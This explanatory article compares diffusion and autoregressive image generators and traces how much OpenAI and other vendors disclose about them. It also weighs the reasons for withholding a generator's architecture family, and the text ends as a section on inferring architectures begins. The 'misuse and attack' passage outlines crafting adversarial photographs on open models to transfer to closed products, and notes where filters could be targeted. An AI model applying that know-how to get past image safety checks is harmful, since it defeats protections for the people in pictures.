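# Undisclosed image generator architectures: diffusion, autoregression and what secrecy means for evaluation and safety

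## How diffusion and autoregressive models make an image

An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. It uses neural networks trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. The two main designs are diffusion and autoregressive models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture remains. An autoregressive model makes the picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces already in place, much as a language model writes text one word-fragment at a time. Many recent systems combine the two.

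Most of the leading image generators are closed products. Anyone can send them a prompt, but the vendors keep the networks private, and some will not say which family a model belongs to. OpenAI declined to answer that question about ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. How much this secrecy matters to safety testers depends on what they could learn from knowing the family. Some hazards come from the mechanism that draws the picture, while others have more to do with the training data or the filters around the generator. Testers need to know roughly how the mechanism works to tell these hazards apart, and they can learn this from open models, whose makers publish the design.

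*An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) traces the past decade of image generation from generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a critic, to diffusion models, which became the standard for high-quality pictures. Autoregressive image generation dates back at least to PixelCNN, a 2016 model that predicted raw pixels one after another, according to *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It became practical once researchers learned to compress a picture into a short list of codes and predict those instead. Since 2024, larger models of this kind have competed with diffusion on quality.

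### Diffusion

Training starts from a clean picture, x_0. The training program draws random noise ε, one random number for every number in the picture, and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The index t marks how noisy the mixture is. The quantity ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) on a schedule that the designers fix beforehand. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, for instance, the picture enters with weight 0.5 and the noise with weight 0.87, so a viewer could make out large shapes and little else. The network, ε_θ, receives the mixture, the index t and the caption c, and has to guess the noise. Training adjusts its weights θ to make this error small:

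L = E‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, t, c)‖²

E stands for the average over pictures, noise draws and noise levels. The network therefore learns to identify the noise in a noisy picture, given its caption.

Generation puts that skill to work on noise with no picture behind it. The network guesses the noise in a purely random array, and rearranging the mixing formula turns the guess into an estimate of the clean picture:

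x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

The first estimate is blurry, close to an average of all the pictures that would fit the prompt, so the sampler, the procedure that runs the network, refines it. The sampler mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before and runs the network again, usually for some tens of steps. Each step revises the whole image at once. Large shapes settle early, while the noise is strong, and fine detail comes late. The random starting array comes from a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so the same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture.

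A colour picture of 1024×1024 pixels holds more than three million numbers, and running a large network over all of them thirty times takes a lot of computation. Most practical high-resolution systems therefore generate in a compact latent space and use a decoder to turn the result into pixels, as NVIDIA's *PiD* project page explains. The usual compressor is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to compress a picture into a small array of numbers and rebuild it. The formulas above stay the same, but x_0 now stands for the compressed array.

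Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, and this section groups them together. In training, it mixes a picture x with noise ε along a straight line, x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε, and the network learns to predict the direction from noise to picture, x − ε. The sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. The models in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) use flow matching and take 50 steps per picture.

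H3-Image is a current full-size example of an open diffusion model. The Chinese company MiniMax released its weights in November 2026 for generating images from text, working from reference images, and editing. 财经网's *MiniMax H3-Image 开源，10秒内生成4K图像* (2026), a company press text on a Chinese business site, describes a diffusion transformer with 33.1 billion parameters in 50 layers, a separate vision-language model (Qwen3-VL) that encodes the prompt, and a VAE that encodes and decodes the images. MiniMax says the model generates a 4096×4096 image in under ten seconds, partly because it uses fewer sampling steps. Language models are also built on transformers, so a vendor who says only that an image model "uses a transformer" has not disclosed whether it is diffusion or autoregressive.

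### Autoregression

A language model picks each next token from a finite vocabulary. Pictures have no such vocabulary, so an autoregressive image model needs an image tokeniser, a network that compresses a picture into a grid of codes and can turn the codes back into pixels.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, for example, uses a tokeniser with about 642 million parameters. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes how it cuts a picture into patches of 16×16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector of 24 numbers, and replaces that vector with an entry from a fixed codebook of 196,560. A 256×256 picture becomes 256 tokens, compared with 1,024 if the patches were 8×8. Picking one codebook entry takes about 17.6 bits, while the raw patch holds 6,144, so the tokeniser compresses the picture roughly 350-fold. The compression loses some detail. In side-by-side crops, both this tokeniser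 and the older one from the open model Emu3.5 altered fine details and small lettering. The generator cannot restore what the tokeniser cannot represent.

With the picture z as a list of tokens z_1 to z_T, the model splits the probability of the whole list into a product:

p(z | c) = ∏ p(z_i | z_1, …, z_{i−1}, c)

This factorization is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. The network reads the prompt and all tokens so far, and gives every entry in the codebook a score, or logit. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the sampler draws one entry and adds it to the list. Training uses the same loss as for text, −log p of the true next token, averaged over positions and pictures. Temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the sampler always takes the top-scoring entry (greedy decoding). In its basic form, this method can't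 change a token after drawing it, so the bottom of the picture has to fit whatever the top already contains. A diffusion sampler can still shift an object halfway through the run.

Because pictures are now tokens, text and images fit into one sequence. NVIDIA built its image model by continuing to train a language model, Nemotron 3 Nano, on about 374 million captioned pictures. The same network also accepts reference images as tokens in the prompt. It has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Z-Image, a diffusion model, generated about 48 million of the training pictures. An autoregressive generator can thus learn from diffusion images and perhaps imitate their look, which matters when trying to guess a hidden architecture from its output.

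According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), NVIDIA released the weights, tokeniser, model definition and code to run Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B on 25 November 2026, under terms that allow only non-commercial research and evaluation. With these, an outside researcher can compute every probability in the product above.

The straightforward way to order the tokens is raster order, left to right and top to bottom, like text on a page. Next-scale prediction orders them by resolution instead. The model first predicts a tiny version of the picture, then progressively larger ones. Each step produces all the tokens for one resolution together, based on all the coarser versions. According to the model card of *HMAR*, a generator of this type, this approach has helped narrow the gap with diffusion in speed and quality, but picture quality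 suffers because tokens generated in parallel cannot take account of one another. The process resembles diffusion more than writing, since the whole picture is there from the start and gradually sharpens.

Tokens can also be continuous, meaning vectors of ordinary numbers with no codebook. The accuracy of the codebook often limits how faithful a discrete-token picture can be, as *MAR-GRPO* (2026) points out, and continuous tokens avoid that loss. But without a finite list of options, the network can't assign a probability to each one, and if it simply outputs its best-guess vector, it ends up predicting an average. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *BLIP3-o* that a model trained on squared error gives almost the same image on every run of a prompt. To avoid this, they and others generate the vectors by diffusion or flow matching, which combines the two families of model.

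### Guidance

Left to themselves, both kinds of model follow the prompt rather loosely. Classifier-free guidance, or guidance for short, strengthens the prompt's influence. During training the program blanks out the caption for a share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without. During generation the sampler asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference. In a diffusion model this happens to the predicted noise, with ∅ for the empty prompt:

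ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, c) + λ · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

In an autoregressive model it happens to the logits:

logit_λ = logit_c + λ · [logit_c − logit_∅]

Setting λ to 0 turns guidance off. Suppose the prompt asks for oranges in a bowl, and the next patch could either repeat the grey background (logit 3.0 with or without the prompt) or begin the edge of an orange (2.0 with the prompt, 1.0 without). Without guidance, the background scores higher. At λ = 2, the background stays at 3.0 and the orange rises to 4.0. A negative prompt, which describes what the picture should avoid, can also replace the empty prompt.

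The invented numbers follow a pattern seen in real models. Zhou and colleagues took three open autoregressive models, from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, and decoded greedily without guidance. The pictures collapsed into nearly a single colour. When they decoded from only the difference between the two sets of logits, the pictures had too much texture. Measurements on 500 images supported these observations. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fact that neighbouring patches in photographs are very often alike. Repeating the last token is therefore a good prediction whatever the prompt, and this tendency overwhelms the weaker signal from the prompt. They prove that this can happen even in a well-trained model, though the proof concerns a transformer with a single attention layer, which is far simpler than the models they tested. Greedy decoding also shows the effect at its strongest,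 because ordinary sampling is more random.

Guidance came to autoregressive models from diffusion, but most explanations of why it works in diffusion rely on the mathematics of denoising, which has no counterpart in token prediction. In both families, guidance requires two predictions per step, which roughly doubles the computation, and the value of λ changes how closely a picture follows its prompt. An outside tester of a closed product ordinarily cannot see λ, so measurements of prompt-following partly reflect an unknown setting.

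### Probabilities, and the length of a run

An autoregressive model, unlike a diffusion model, lets anyone with access to the network compute the exact probability it assigns to a token sequence. They feed in the sequence and multiply the probabilities the network gives for each token, following the product formula. This also works with guidance, because the guided logits can be converted to probabilities too.

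NVIDIA's training procedure relies on these probabilities. In its reinforcement-learning stage, the model generates 32 candidate pictures for each prompt and a second model scores them. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the better candidates and lowers it in the worse ones. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* stresses that the factorised form allows the objective used for language models to carry over directly. NVIDIA also uses the probabilities to check consistency between generation and training, which run on separate software. The procedure discards any picture for which the two sets of probabilities differ by more than 5 per cent per token on average.

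For a large diffusion model, computing the exact probability of a finished picture is impractical because it requires summing over all the noisy routes that could have led to it. The denoising errors, suitably weighted, give a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability. With flow matching, one can estimate the probability by following a picture back to noise and tracking how the density changes, though the estimate contains numerical error. Bounds and estimates are enough for many purposes, but discrete tokens give a cleaner starting point for membership inference, which tests whether a particular photograph was in the training data by checking whether the model assigns it a suspiciously high probability.

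The exact probability computed by an autoregressive model applies to a token sequence, and several sequences can decode to pictures that look the same. Models with continuous tokens don't provide exact probabilities when a diffusion process generates the tokens. A user of a closed product who receives only the finished picture gets no probabilities, whichever type of model made it.

The families also divide the work into steps differently. A tokeniser that compresses 16-fold along each side, as NVIDIA's does, turns a 1024×1024-pixel picture into a grid of 64×64 = 4,096 tokens. An autoregressive model working in plain raster order makes 4,096 predictions, each starting only after the previous one has finished. A diffusion model with 30 steps and guidance runs its network about 60 times, each time over the whole picture.

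Diffusion's sixty passes are far fewer than the autoregressive model's 4,096, but each one processes the whole latent grid. An autoregressive model stores its earlier results and computes only one new position per prediction, which with guidance makes 8,192 position-computations for the picture. Sixty diffusion passes over a grid of the same size make 245,760. By this crude count, which ignores the size of the networks and the computation needed to look back over earlier tokens, diffusion does thirty times as much arithmetic. However, it processes many positions at once, which suits graphics chips, whereas the autoregressive model must finish each prediction before starting the next. NVIDIA's reference set-up for its own model uses four H100 data-centre chips to make pictures of this size, 凤凰网 reports. Next-scale prediction greatly reduces the number of sequential steps, needing only ten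 rounds of prediction for ten resolutions.

### Where the families merge

Published designs have for some time been blurring, in several ways, the distinction between diffusion models, which denoise the whole image, and autoregressive models, which predict it part by part.

In one common hybrid, an autoregressive network processes the prompt and a diffusion network generates the image from its output. BLIP3-o, an open model from Salesforce and several universities (May 2025), uses this design. Its language model processes the prompt together with a set of learned query vectors, which come to encode what the image should show. Conditioned on these vectors, a diffusion transformer uses flow matching to generate a compact description of the image, made up of 64 vectors in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. A second diffusion network turns the 64 vectors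 into pixels. The language model stays frozen while the image part trains, so it keeps its text abilities. Chen and colleagues compared this design with others and found that CLIP features trained faster and gave better images than VAE features, and that flow matching worked better than squared error. They chose the general layout because outsiders suspected that GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, used it.

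BLIP3-o is hard to classify as either diffusion or autoregressive. The network that interprets the prompt originated as an autoregressive model, but a diffusion process produces every pixel value in the image. A vendor with such a design could truthfully describe it as either.

Other designs put the diffusion inside each token. The large network goes through the picture autoregressively, but where it would normally score a codebook it hands over a feature vector, and a small diffusion network (a diffusion head) turns noise into the continuous token for that spot. *Drift-AR* (2026) writes out the training loss for MAR, the model that introduced the scheme:

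L = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t | t, z_AR)‖²

This is the diffusion loss from above, except that the clean x behind the mixture x_t is now a single token and the large network's feature z_AR replaces the caption. Such models have grown well beyond laboratory scale; *MAR-GRPO* cites NextStep, whose autoregressive network has 14 billion parameters. Sampling involves both kinds of sequence, a long one over positions and a short one over noise levels at each position.

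Another approach trains one transformer with both losses, using next-token prediction for text tokens and denoising for image tokens, with different rules for which tokens may attend to which. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) names JanusFlow as an early example that used flow matching for the images. The same weights are used for planning and rendering, so an investigator has no boundary at which to separate the two stages.

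Diffusion can also work on discrete tokens instead of continuous values. NVIDIA released such a model in July 2026, four months before its autoregressive one. The model card, NVIDIA's *NL Diffusion Image* (2026), describes a masked diffusion transformer of about 8 billion parameters. In a masked diffusion model, hidden tokens serve as the noise. Generation starts with every token hidden, and each step fills in many positions at once until none is left. The model uses the tokeniser of Emu3.5, an autoregressive model, so both represent images with the same set of tokens but generate those tokens differently. NVIDIA's demonstration page, *Nemotron Labs Diffusion Image*, reports that the masked model is 42.4 times faster than Emu3.5 at 1024×1024. Some of that speedup may come from model size rather than the order of generation, since Emu3.5 is about four times as large.

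Even specialists do not use the labels in the same way. NVIDIA calls its mask-filling model diffusion. *MAR-GRPO*, in its survey of earlier work, lists models that predict codebook tokens "in raster order or mask-based manner" under autoregression. Two closely related procedures therefore have opposite names, and a vendor's one-word answer about its architecture could mislead an evaluator even if the answer was honest. The table compares the published designs on the properties that such an answer leaves out.

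| Open model | What it generates | How | Exact probability of the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3-Image | continuous latents | diffusion over the whole picture | no |
| Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B | discrete tokens | one after another | yes, for the tokens |
| BLIP3-o | continuous image features | language model, then two diffusion stages | no |
| MAR, NextStep | continuous tokens | autoregressive, with a diffusion head for each token | no |
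| NL-Diffusion-Image | discrete tokens | many blanks filled per step | no, a bound |

An evaluator would do better to ask whether the tokens are discrete, in what order the model generates them, which network processes the prompt, and which one produces the pixels. Each question has a definite answer for every model in the table.

### The product around the generator

The generator is one component of what a vendor sells. In outline, a request to a typical commercial product passes through something like this:

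prompt → input filter → prompt rewriter or reasoning model → generator → upscaler → output filter → watermark → user

An input filter checks the prompt, and any picture the user has uploaded, against the vendor's rules. A language model then expands a short request into a detailed description, or plans the picture at greater length, perhaps with a web search. The generator makes one or more candidates. An upscaler may enlarge the chosen one, and an output filter inspects it. The system also adds a watermark, a signal in the pixels that lets a detector identify the picture as machine-made. The filters and monitors together form the safety stack. Vendors vary the order and leave stages out, and some filter the rewritten prompt as well as the original.

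Every stage can change results that an outsider would attribute to the generator. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* allows an unusually clean comparison because it reports scores for the same generator in NVIDIA's new system with and without language models. On GenEval2, which tests how well images match prompts that combine objects, counts and positions, the 30-billion-parameter generator scores 31.71 alone. The score rises to 52.56 when NVIDIA's own language models plan the image, request up to four candidates and pick the best. With OpenAI's GPT-6 in the planning role, it reaches 65.43, about double the score of the generator alone. The paper does not separate the effects of planning, search and selection, and the gains vary considerably between tests. It also lists a score of 81.00 for OpenAI's closed GPT Image 2, but how that product divides the work internally is unknown, so the score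 is not reliable evidence about a generator.

Systems in which a language model directs a separate image generator are becoming common. *Agentic Visual Generation*, a paper that classifies systems that plan, inspect and revise pictures, reports that most current ones put a language or vision-language model in control and use the image generator as a tool. From outside, such a system is hard to distinguish from a generator with a language model built in. BLIP3-o can interpret "an animal with a long nose" without a rewritten prompt because it contains a language model, according to its developers. A plain diffusion model would draw the same animal if a good prompt rewriter first changed the phrase to "elephant".

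Later stages can also obscure which type of model made an image. Many systems decode the latent array to pixels and then enlarge the result with a separate network. NVIDIA's PiD does both with one diffusion model that works directly on pixels. If a vendor attached such a decoder to an autoregressive generator, the composition would come from the autoregressive model and the fine texture from the diffusion decoder, so a forensic test based on texture would identify the decoder's type instead of the generator's.

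Safety filters work largely the same way with either kind of generator, because they check the text and the finished image. NVIDIA's demonstration of its masked diffusion model runs the same safety model on the prompt and the image, and visitors cannot switch it off. Such a filter could be used with an autoregressive generator without modification. However, filters also make it harder to tell what the generator did. A closed product may give the user the same refusal message whether the input filter caught a word, the reasoning model declined to plan the image, or the output filter rejected an image the generator had made.

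## What vendors say about their image generators, and why some withhold it

Researchers can inspect an open model directly, but for a closed product they depend on what the vendor publishes. A vendor may disclose the family a model belongs to but not its size, or describe the filters around a generator in detail but reveal nothing about its training data. Over five years, for example, OpenAI wrote steadily more about its safety filters and less about the generator behind them.

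### OpenAI's record from 2021 to 2026

In early 2021, OpenAI published a research paper describing the first DALL·E as an autoregressive transformer with 12 billion parameters, trained on 250 million captioned pictures, with a tokeniser that turned each picture into 1,024 codes. It published a paper on DALL·E 2's diffusion design in 2022. The October 2023 paper on DALL·E 3 explained how better captions in the training data made the model follow prompts more closely. It left out most of how OpenAI had built and trained the model, though readers could still tell that it used diffusion.

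On 25 March 2025 OpenAI launched an image generator built into GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) came out the same day. A system card is a vendor's account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards, and in this one OpenAI named the family outright. DALL·E was a diffusion model, it wrote, while the new generator was "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". OpenAI called this a fundamental difference and attributed three new capabilities to it, all of which it said posed new risks:

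- **Image-to-image transformation.** The model could take one or more pictures and produce an altered or related one.
- **Photorealism.** Its output could, in some cases, look like a photograph.
- **Instruction following.** It could carry out detailed requests, including requests for legible text and instructional diagrams.

OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, such a model could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them, or provide schematics and instructions for making weapons.

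This is the clearest statement by a major vendor that an image generator's architecture bears on its safety. But diffusion models can also do all three things. H3-Image edits pictures, and diffusion became the standard method because its pictures looked good. How well a model follows instructions depends largely on the network that reads the prompt, which can be a language model in either family. The first DALL·E also fits the claim poorly, since it was autoregressive but produced small pictures that few people would have mistaken for photographs.

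OpenAI's sentence also combines two properties: the generator is autoregressive, and it is embedded in ChatGPT. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI credits the embedding, saying that because the generator is inside GPT-4o, it "can use everything it knows" when making images. The card contains no experiment that varies one property while holding the other fixed. It compares the new generator with DALL·E 3 on demographic bias, but the two differ in too many ways for that comparison to isolate the effect of autoregression. The card is good evidence that OpenAI's new system could do more than its old one, but it only weakly supports autoregression as the cause.

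The card also describes safeguards that any product accepting photo uploads needs, including one based on diffusion. OpenAI compared every upload with known child sexual abuse material, using software from the child-safety organisation Thorn. It also trained a classifier to sort uploads by whether they showed a photorealistic adult, a photorealistic child or no photorealistic person, and at launch it refused to edit photorealistic pictures of children. OpenAI changed some of its rules at this time too. With DALL·E it had tried to prevent any picture of a public figure, but the new system allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out or the picture broke another rule. Anyone who compared the two products from outside and found more pictures of politicians in the new one would have been measuring the effect of this rule change along with that of the new architecture.

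In December 2025 OpenAI released a successor, gpt-image-1.5. The launch post, *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), promoted more precise editing and generation up to four times as fast.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI described it only as a "generalist model" or "GPT for images", and declined to say whether it is diffusion, autoregressive or hybrid. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) attributes the refusal to Boyuan Chen, the research lead, who confirmed that the architecture had been "revamped from scratch". Neither outlet reports a reason for the refusal.

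"GPT for images" could describe either an autoregressive model or a diffusion model. The phrase hints at autoregression because OpenAI's GPT language models are autoregressive, but GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, and a diffusion transformer also fits that description. Chen's remark also makes it unsafe to assume that the 2025 label still applies. If OpenAI rebuilt the model from scratch, the family its predecessor belonged to is at most a clue to the new model's family.

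OpenAI disclosed more about the system around the generator than about the generator itself. In a "thinking" mode, the system researches the request, plans the composition and can search the web before it generates an image. The Next Web calls this an architectural change, which is reasonable if "architecture" means the whole product, but the label doesn't explain how the generator produces pixels. The outlet also reports a knowledge cutoff of December 2025, which reveals a little about the training data.

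OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) doesn't disclose the generator's architecture family, parameter count or training data, but it does explain each layer of the safety stack. Classifiers screen the request first. A reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished image before the user sees it. The card reports separately how many violating images the prompt layer and the image layer catch. It also says that OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn harmful requests into harmless ones, so a tester who asks for a forbidden image and gets a harmless one can't conclude that the generator is unable to make the forbidden one.

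OpenAI also changed its explanation of the risk. In 2025 it attributed new dangers to a new kind of model, but in the 2.0 card it attributed them to "heightened realism", which could make deepfakes more convincing. Outsiders can check the later explanation more easily because they can judge realism from the pictures.

OpenAI treated biological risk more cautiously for Images 2.0 than for the GPT-4o generator because of the images the model produced. For the GPT-4o generator, despite the "fundamental difference" in architecture, OpenAI ran no new evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, beyond those it had already done for GPT-4o. For Images 2.0, it asked a bioweapons expert to examine infographics generated from dangerous prompts. The expert found that a limited number were accurate enough that they might help a novice, and OpenAI then applied the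 safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability. Neither the expert nor a reader of the system card needed to know the model's architecture to understand that decision.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. It doesn't give the architecture family or size of either. It adds a section on training data, which lists public material from the internet, material from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI says it filters the data to reduce personal information and harmful content, including sexual material involving minors. The section begins "Like OpenAI's other models", and the description is general enough to fit most of them. It doesn't name any datasets or give the number of pictures, so an outsider couldn't use it to find out whether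 a particular photographer's work was included.

The 2.5 card breaks down its filter results by type of harm, such as violence or extremism, which its predecessor did not. But it no longer separates blocks made by the prompt check from those made by the image check, so the older card is more useful for judging what each one contributes.

OpenAI released the latest version, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports usage of 4 billion pictures a week across the company's image tools. Developers can again choose between a Flare and a Sunburst model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page lists a system card for the release that covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance (ways of showing where an image came from).

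### Vendors that name the family

Other companies have disclosed which family of architecture a commercial image model belongs to without publishing the model. In August 2024 the German company Black Forest Labs described its FLUX.1 models, including a version it sold only as a service, as 12-billion-parameter transformers trained with flow matching. That December, xAI introduced Aurora, the image generator in its Grok chatbot, as an autoregressive network trained on billions of examples from the internet. Google described Imagen 3 as a latent diffusion model in a 2024 report.

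The table sets these beside OpenAI's products and two of the open models from the previous section.

| Model | Date | Family the vendor named | Other details it published | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E (OpenAI) | early 2021 | autoregressive | size, tokeniser, amount of training data | research paper |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | October 2023 | diffusion | captioning method | research paper |
| FLUX.1 pro (Black Forest Labs) | August 2024 | diffusion (flow matching) | size | launch post |
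| Aurora (xAI) | December 2024 | autoregressive | broad description of training data | launch post |
| GPT-4o image generation (OpenAI) | March 2025 | autoregressive | link to GPT-4o, safety stack | system card |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | declined to say | thinking mode, knowledge cutoff, safety stack | press coverage, system card |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (OpenAI) | September 2026 | none in the system card | broad data sources, safety stack | system card |
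| H3-Image (MiniMax) | November 2026 | diffusion | size, prompt encoder, weights | press text, release |
| Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B (NVIDIA) | November 2026 | autoregressive | size, tokeniser, training method, weights | paper, release |

A company can name its model's architecture family and disclose little else. xAI's one-sentence description of Aurora identifies the family but doesn't give enough detail to reproduce the model or check its training data. OpenAI's cards for 2.0 and 2.5 don't name the family, but they contain far more about safeguards. Which vendor is more transparent depends on what the reader wants to know.

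The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly academic assessment of AI developers, scores each company on 100 indicators covering what goes into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average fell from 58 to 40 in the 2025 edition, though the two years are not strictly comparable because some indicators changed and new companies were added. Midjourney, which sells image generation, shared the lowest score with xAI, at 14, while IBM scored 95. The index is only a rough guide to image products because it scores most companies on a flagship language model, although Midjourney's score does concern an image company. The weakest areas across the industry included training data, computing power, and what happens to models in use. A vendor could name the family of its image generator without disclosing any of this.

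### Competition

OpenAI gave its general reasons for secrecy in March 2023, in the technical report on its language model GPT-4. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the bigger reason at the time, and that he expected safety to become more important.

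Even that report named the model's family, describing GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next token, which makes it autoregressive. OpenAI withheld the details that cost money to work out. It declined to name the family of Images 2.0, although it had done so for GPT-4 and, a year before Images 2.0, for its own image generator. The reasons from 2023 may still apply, but they did not stop OpenAI from naming the family then.

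Revealing whether a generator uses diffusion or autoregression would give competitors little help. Every serious rival already knows how to build both kinds of model, and open examples of each come with weights and technical descriptions. A rival who learned that Images 2.0 is autoregressive would still lack the knowledge that is harder to acquire: which pictures to train on, how to caption them, how to design the tokeniser, and what to reward in the last stages of training.

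Still, the name of the architecture family has some value to rivals. Large training runs are expensive, and a rival choosing between two designs would like to know which one the market leader chose. The Next Web reports that Images 2.0 went to the top of the Image Arena leaderboard within 12 hours, by the widest margin in the leaderboard's history. Confirming the model's family might have saved some experiments for a competitor planning its next model that week. This is a reason for silence at launch, but it weakens as rivals run their own comparisons and catch up.

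A rumour about GPT-4o's design influenced BLIP3-o's developers within two months of the launch. OpenAI had already officially described the model as autoregressive, but the developers were following a more specific guess, that a language model passed its output to a diffusion stage. That hint about how the parts fit together helped them in a way that the label "autoregressive" did not.

### Imitation

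A rival can also copy a model's behaviour without learning how it works, by training another model on its outputs. Developers call this distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes an operation that the company traced back to the first week of July. The operators manipulated exchanges with the models to draw out "protected reasoning", the internal record that a model keeps while working through a task and that users do not normally see. They did this without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI argued that others could reproduce a model's abilities more easily with records of this reasoning.

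OpenAI followed this in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which presents copying as a safety problem with national-security implications. The White House science office had already raised the concern on 23 April 2026, two days after the launch of Images 2.0, in a memorandum finding that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. The think tank CNAS (2026), which cites the memorandum, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil. It lists MiniMax, the maker of H3-Image, among the companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation.

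So OpenAI had a current reason to be careful about imitators when it declined to describe Images 2.0. But its posts concern the hidden reasoning of its models, so extending that reason to an image generator's architecture family is an inference. Images 2.0 does have some reasoning to protect, because its thinking mode uses the company's reasoning models to plan pictures. A leaked plan could show a rival how the system turns a short request into a detailed layout, but that is separate from whether diffusion or autoregression then draws the layout.

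A model can also be trained to copy images from a generator of a different family. NVIDIA, for example, trained its autoregressive model partly on a diffusion model's output. This needed the images and their captions, so how the diffusion model made them did not matter. Knowing the family would help an imitator more if they could get the model's token probabilities, which closed products ordinarily withhold. Limiting bulk use and monitoring for coordinated accounts address the risk of copying more directly than keeping the design secret.

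### Misuse and attack

Disclosing only whether a generator uses diffusion or autoregression seems unlikely to help people make harmful pictures, though that is a possible safety reason for withholding the design. People who want to avoid OpenAI's filters can already download an open model of either kind and run it without any. To get a harmful picture out of ChatGPT, they would have to get past the classifiers and the reasoning monitor, which check text and finished images regardless of the type of generator.

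Knowing a generator's family could also help with a more technical attack. An attacker can take an open model, compute tiny changes to a photograph that mislead the model, and upload the altered photograph to a closed product in the hope that it has the same effect there. The attack is more likely to work when the two models are alike, so knowing the family could help the attacker choose an open model. The benefit is modest, since an attacker who doesn't know the family can prepare one version on an open diffusion model and another on an autoregressive one. Knowing the exact tokeniser or image encoder would help much more, so a vendor has a better case for keeping that private.

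Security is also a poor explanation for the secrecy, given what OpenAI does publish. An attacker can use the 2.0 system card to learn the order of the safety checks, see that the image check catches more violating pictures than the prompt check, and decide where to concentrate. OpenAI evidently decided that publishing this account of its safeguards was worth the risk, and naming the architecture family would add little risk.

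### Lawsuits and labels

Outsiders have suggested another motive, legal exposure, which OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did not mention. Companies train generators on enormous numbers of pictures, many of them copyrighted, and artists and picture agencies have sued over it. A detailed list of training data could show claimants which of their works were used. This would explain why the data section of the 2.5 card is so general.

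Legal risk only partly explains why a vendor would withhold whether its generator uses diffusion or autoregression. Artists who sued the image company Stability AI in January 2023 argued that its diffusion model holds compressed copies of their pictures, and a defendant might avoid describing its own model publicly so as not to support such an argument. But a claimant can make a similar argument about an autoregressive model that reproduces a training picture. A court can also order a company to hand over technical documents under seal, so withholding them from the public may delay a case but is unlikely to decide it.

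The last and more innocent explanation is that Images 2.0 may have no simple label. Hybrid designs were common by 2026, and even "autoregressive" may have been an incomplete description of the GPT-4o generator. One of OpenAI's launch pictures showed a whiteboard on which a diffusion stage followed the transformer, and the newsletter Interconnects guessed that the model drafted a picture autoregressively and passed the draft to a diffusion model. If Images 2.0 has several generating stages, a researcher might reasonably hesitate to label it in front of journalists.

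This would explain why OpenAI declined to say "diffusion" or "autoregressive", but it explains less well why OpenAI also declined to say "hybrid", which was another of the options according to The Next Web. OpenAI could have said that several kinds of model contribute without giving details, much as it described its filters in general terms without publishing them.

Competition at launch is the most believable of these reasons, but it justifies delaying disclosure better than refusing it permanently.

 

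The other reasons for withholding the architecture's name are weak, but safety testers lose little without it, because the name alone would tell them about as little as it would tell a competitor. Finer design details would be more useful to both, so a vendor has a stronger case for sharing them with evaluators in confidence than for publishing them in a system card.

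## Inferring a hidden architecture from the images

When a vendor won't describe a generator's architecture, outsiders can still try to infer it from the images. The most detailed attempts to do so concern the generator OpenAI built into GPT-4o in March 2025. OpenAI had already called it autoregressive, but that left open whether the autoregressive network produced the final image itself or passed its output to a diffusion model to produce it.

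### A classifier with two answers

Yan, Ye and colleagues ran the best-known test in April 2025 (*GPT-ImgEval*). OpenAI did not yet sell developers access to the generator, so the team wrote scripts that typed prompts into the ChatGPT website and saved the results. Each prompt went into a new window so that earlier requests could not influence later ones.

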